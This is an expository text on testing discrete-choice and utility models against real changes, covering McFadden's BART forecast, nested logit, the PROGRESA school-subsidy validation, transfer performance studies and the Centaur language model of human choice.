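Barnes and colleagues tested their models on roads that were already in the data. A more direct test of the justification is to fit utility weights to choices people made before a change, forecast their choices after it, and compare the forecast with what they did. Economists have run the best-known tests of this kind, one on a new railway and one on a new school subsidy.

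### A new railway in San Francisco

In 1972, Daniel McFadden's group at Berkeley surveyed commuters in the San Francisco area, where Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was about to open. The group fitted a model to these commuters' choices and used it to predict how the same people would travel to work in 1975, when the trains were running (McFadden, 2001, *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of a Nobel lecture).

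The model is the multinomial logit, which applies the maximum entropy formula to a single choice. If Vᵢ is the weighted sum of option i's features, the probability of choosing i is exp(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the person's options. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) gives the weights for a version fitted to 771 workers, who could drive alone, share a car or take a bus. A minute of walking lowers utility by 0.069 and a minute on a bus by 0.026, so these commuters disliked a minute's walk as much as 2.7 minutes on the bus. Other features include the cost relative to the person's wage, the wait when changing buses and the number of cars per driver in the household.

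To forecast the use of BART, the researchers calculated how long each person's journey by train would take and what it would cost, applied the old weights, and added the new option to the sum. The table shows McFadden's results for 631 people.

| | Drive alone | Share a car | Bus | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast share (%) | 55.8 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| Standard error | 11.4 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
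| Actual share (%) | 59.9 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 6.2 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden (2002) writes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that this forecast was loosely based on a gravity model, with some boosterism added. A gravity model predicts the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them.

The forecast for BART was almost exactly right, but McFadden admits that this took luck. The standard error was 2.5 points, so any result from about 1 to 11 per cent would have been unsurprising. The model also overestimated bus use by more than a fifth and underestimated how many people would drive alone. It was better at predicting the number of BART riders than at identifying them. The 39 people who took BART had an average forecast probability of doing so of 29 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for those who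 drove alone. The probabilities assigned to people who travelled another way made up nearly three quarters of the 40 expected riders.

### The missing walkers

Train also reports a less successful forecast, which distinguishes between ways of reaching the bus or train:

| Way to work | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Share a car | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Walk to the bus | 11.4 | 10.7 |
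| Drive to the bus | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Walk to BART | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Take a bus to BART | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Drive to BART | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The three BART rows add up to a forecast share of 12.3 per cent, nearly twice the actual 6.8 per cent. The forecast was closer to the official 15 per cent than to the actual share.

Train then excluded the four people who had walked to BART, removed that option from everyone else's choices, and recalculated the shares. The new forecast and actual shares are all the same as those in McFadden's table. The famous match therefore seems to come from a comparison the researchers made after they knew that hardly anyone walked to the station. McFadden later wrote that the group had been to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

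Train found that one cause of the errors was bad data about the new situation. The researchers took walking times from a simulation of the 1980 network and removed the bus lines that did not yet exist, but forgot to lengthen the walks. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the pre-BART data as in the post-BART data, although the bus system had hardly changed. The understated walking times made buses look more convenient than they were, and better utility weights would not have corrected this.

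The larger error concerned the model's constant for each way of travelling, which stands for everything the features leave out, such as comfort or fear of crime. Nobody could estimate a constant for BART before it opened, just as nobody can estimate Barnes and colleagues' road-specific parameters for an unbuilt road. The researchers assumed that walking to BART had the same constant as walking to a bus. When Train fitted the model again to choices made after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. If all commuters had been alike, explaining the error would have required a drop of about 2.5 points of utility, equivalent to 37 extra minutes of walking a day.

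Train also tested whether commuters valued the measured features differently for BART and buses. For example, trains are more comfortable, and the large car parks around many BART stations might make the walk less pleasant. He found no significant difference in the weights of riding, walking, waiting for the first vehicle or waiting to change. So there is no sign that the mapping from measured features to utility changed when BART opened. The forecast still failed for walkers because something else about the new option mattered.

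### Red buses and blue buses

A forecast can also fail when the features are complete and the weights are right. In the logit model, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), whatever else is available. This makes it easy to add a new option, but it also means the new option takes the same proportion of users from every existing one.

According to McFadden, the standard counterexample comes from work by John Chipman and Gerard Debreu in 1960. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which nobody cares about. All three options have the same utility, so the logit model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. But a driver who did not want the red bus has no reason to take the blue one, so probably half will still drive and a quarter will take each bus.

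The mistake is in how the logit model turns utility into choice. The model gives each option an independent random influence, so it treats a second bus as a second chance for a commuter to find the bus attractive. But whatever puts a commuter off one bus also puts them off the other.

A nested logit model corrects this by grouping similar options. In place of exp(V₁) + exp(V₂), the two buses together contribute

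[exp(sV₁) + exp(sV₂)]^(1/s),

where s is at least 1 and measures how similar they are. If every option has a utility of zero, the buses contribute 2^(1/s) and the car contributes 1. With s = 1 this is the ordinary logit, and a third of commuters drive. With s = 2 the share is 41 per cent, and as s grows it approaches one half. Choices between a car and a single red bus contain no evidence about s, however, so the analyst has to estimate it from choices among other similar options.

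Train tried two models that group the bus and rail options. The ordinary logit had overestimated total use of public transport by 37 per cent, and the grouped models reduced the error to 35 and 22 per cent. Treating similar options as independent therefore caused some of the error, but probably not most of it.

Another remedy is the mixed logit, in which the weights differ from person to person. If half the population strongly prefers cars and the other half strongly prefers buses, the blue bus takes passengers almost entirely from the red one. McFadden illustrates the model with 962 fishing trips in Montana, where some anglers were drawn to sites with campgrounds and others avoided them. The mapping from features to utility can stay fixed for each angler while differing between anglers.

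The maximum entropy model of drivers' routes has the same weakness as the ordinary logit. If a new bridge opens beside an old one, the model predicts that the new bridge will take the same proportion of traffic from distant roads as from the old bridge.

### School subsidies in Mexico

Comparing behaviour before and after a change can mislead if something else changes at the same time. A randomized trial avoids this by comparing people who face the new policy with similar people who don't. In 1997, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The average payment was about a quarter of a family's income. To measure the programme's effects, the organisers randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to a control group.

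In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) predicted the effect of school subsidy payments in Mexico without using data from families who were receiving them. They fitted their model to data from the control villages and from the other villages before the payments began. They published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

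School had no direct cost that varied between families, so past choices did not show how families would respond to a change in its price. But children at school give up the wage they could earn, and that wage did vary. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos and a child who could earn 300. With a subsidy of 100 pesos for attending school, the family has 1,100 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. A family with no subsidy, an income of 1,100 pesos and a child who could earn 200 faces the same choice. The choices of unsubsidised families are therefore evidence about how subsidised families would choose, as long as parents value a peso from the government as much as a peso their child earns.

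Todd and Wolpin's full model is more complicated. Each year, a couple decides whether to try for another child and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home. The couple looks ahead until the woman is 59, so Todd and Wolpin solve a version of Bellman's equation to find the couple's choices. The model also has three types of household, which differ in their tastes and earnings.

Among children aged 12 to 15 who could receive the subsidy, forecast and actual attendance differed by less than one percentage point, at about 75 per cent for girls and 77 per cent for boys. But most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so the increase in attendance is a better test than the level. For girls, Todd and Wolpin forecast an increase of 10.1 points when they started from 1997 conditions in the subsidised villages. The trial measured increases of 7.9 to 10.3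 points, depending on the comparison. The forecasts that started from the control villages were slightly below this range.

The model was less accurate for boys, predicting an increase similar to the girls', while the effects measured in the trial were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, it overestimated attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The close match in overall attendance may also partly reflect errors that cancelled out. The model's forecasts for groups without the subsidy tended to be a few points too low at ages 12 to 15, so its accurate forecasts with the subsidy suggest that it overstated the increase.

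Such a model is useful because it can evaluate policies the trial did not include. Todd and Wolpin estimate that paying nothing before the sixth grade and 43 per cent more from then on would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same cost per family. An unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year would achieve only a fifth of the original gain and cost roughly ten times as much. The trial cannot confirm these forecasts because it tested only one schedule of payments.

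Economists disagree about how much such a validation proves. A researcher can try many versions of a model and keep the one that fits, and holding back the data on subsidised families is meant to guard against this. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* calls the practice intuitively appealing but not well grounded, since a model fitted to all the data would use more information. In a later survey, *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe a long-standing debate in which one side distrusts the assumptions behind models like theirs, while the other points out that an experiment alone can't evaluate untried policies.

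Earlier tests, which Todd and Wolpin review, also gave mixed results. In 1982, a firm offered its workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise found that a model of forward-looking workers, fitted to departures before the offer, predicted the response better than a standard statistical model. When Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's later occupations, their model of forward-looking choice predicted white-collar work better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar work worse.

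### Utility models and flexible predictors

Single forecasts like these can succeed or fail by luck. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) made many comparisons, training each model on one group of people and testing it on another. Their data came from 44 groups, in which each person had stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery.

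They compared two kinds of model. The economic models assume that people assign utility to money and combine it with the chances of winning. One of these, cumulative prospect theory, also lets people misjudge the chances by replacing a probability p with

δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

For instance, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 10 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent. The flexible predictors were random forests and kernel regression, two machine-learning methods that fit patterns in the data without any theory of choice.

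When the training and test data came from the same group, each flexible method predicted slightly better than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The average error of prospect theory was 1.06 times that of the random forest. When the test data came from a different group, the economic models were more reliable. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the test group itself. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

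The utility models' advantage came mainly from predicting choices about unfamiliar lotteries. In data from 30 countries where people judged almost exactly the same lotteries, the two kinds of model transferred about equally well to new people. This supports the claim that a mapping from features to utility is useful when the decision problem changes.

In an example from Andrews and colleagues, people value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A utility of z^0.58 for z dollars fits this valuation, and so does a rule that predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. Suppose a new lottery pays 20 dollars with a 10 per cent chance and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11 dollars. The utility function predicts about 10.9 dollars (the paper prints 10.8). The simple rule predicts 3 dollars, which is less than the lottery's worst prize.

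The flexible methods did especially badly when the training data covered few kinds of lottery. In three of the groups, the prizes were the same in every lottery and only the chances varied. When the methods were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error was typically 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model.

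### Predicting choices without a utility function

A flexible method trained on a much wider range of decisions might therefore transfer well. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a model, Centaur. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicts what a participant will do next without estimating any utility weights.

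Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, and then on experiments that differed from those in its training data. The table shows the average log loss in natural logarithms. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
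| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

In the second test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the original story. The third test is closest to the opening of a new railway, because it adds an option to a familiar choice between two slot machines. Guessing, which assigns equal probability to the three options, gives a loss of 1.10, and the specialised model did only slightly better. An explicit model of how people learn and choose therefore transferred much worse than a language model without one. However, Centaur's training data included tasks with more than three options, so the new task was within the range of its training data.

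These results are not directly comparable with a forecast for BART, because Binz and colleagues gave Centaur each participant's earlier choices when it predicted the next one, while a planner has no record of anyone using the new railway. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some tasks without seeing real choices. In one, a choice between two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, but that task was in its training data.

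Most of the criticism concerns whether Centaur explains human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted to data from any source. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same behaviour, so matching people's choices does not prove that Centaur works as people do. Neither objection shows that its predictions are wrong. But without a known mechanism, an analyst has less basis for judging which changes the model can handle. Centaur also does not provide a value of time that a planner could examine or use in another model.

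As of 2026, the dispute over explanation doesn't settle which approach forecasts better after a real change of policy. Andrews and colleagues suggest a way to find out. Their method can't put an error range on a single forecast like the one for BART, because the situations before and after the change are not random draws from the same source. It could if researchers had a large collection of such changes, with data from before and after each one. They could then compare forecasts from utility models and models like Centaur on the same cases.
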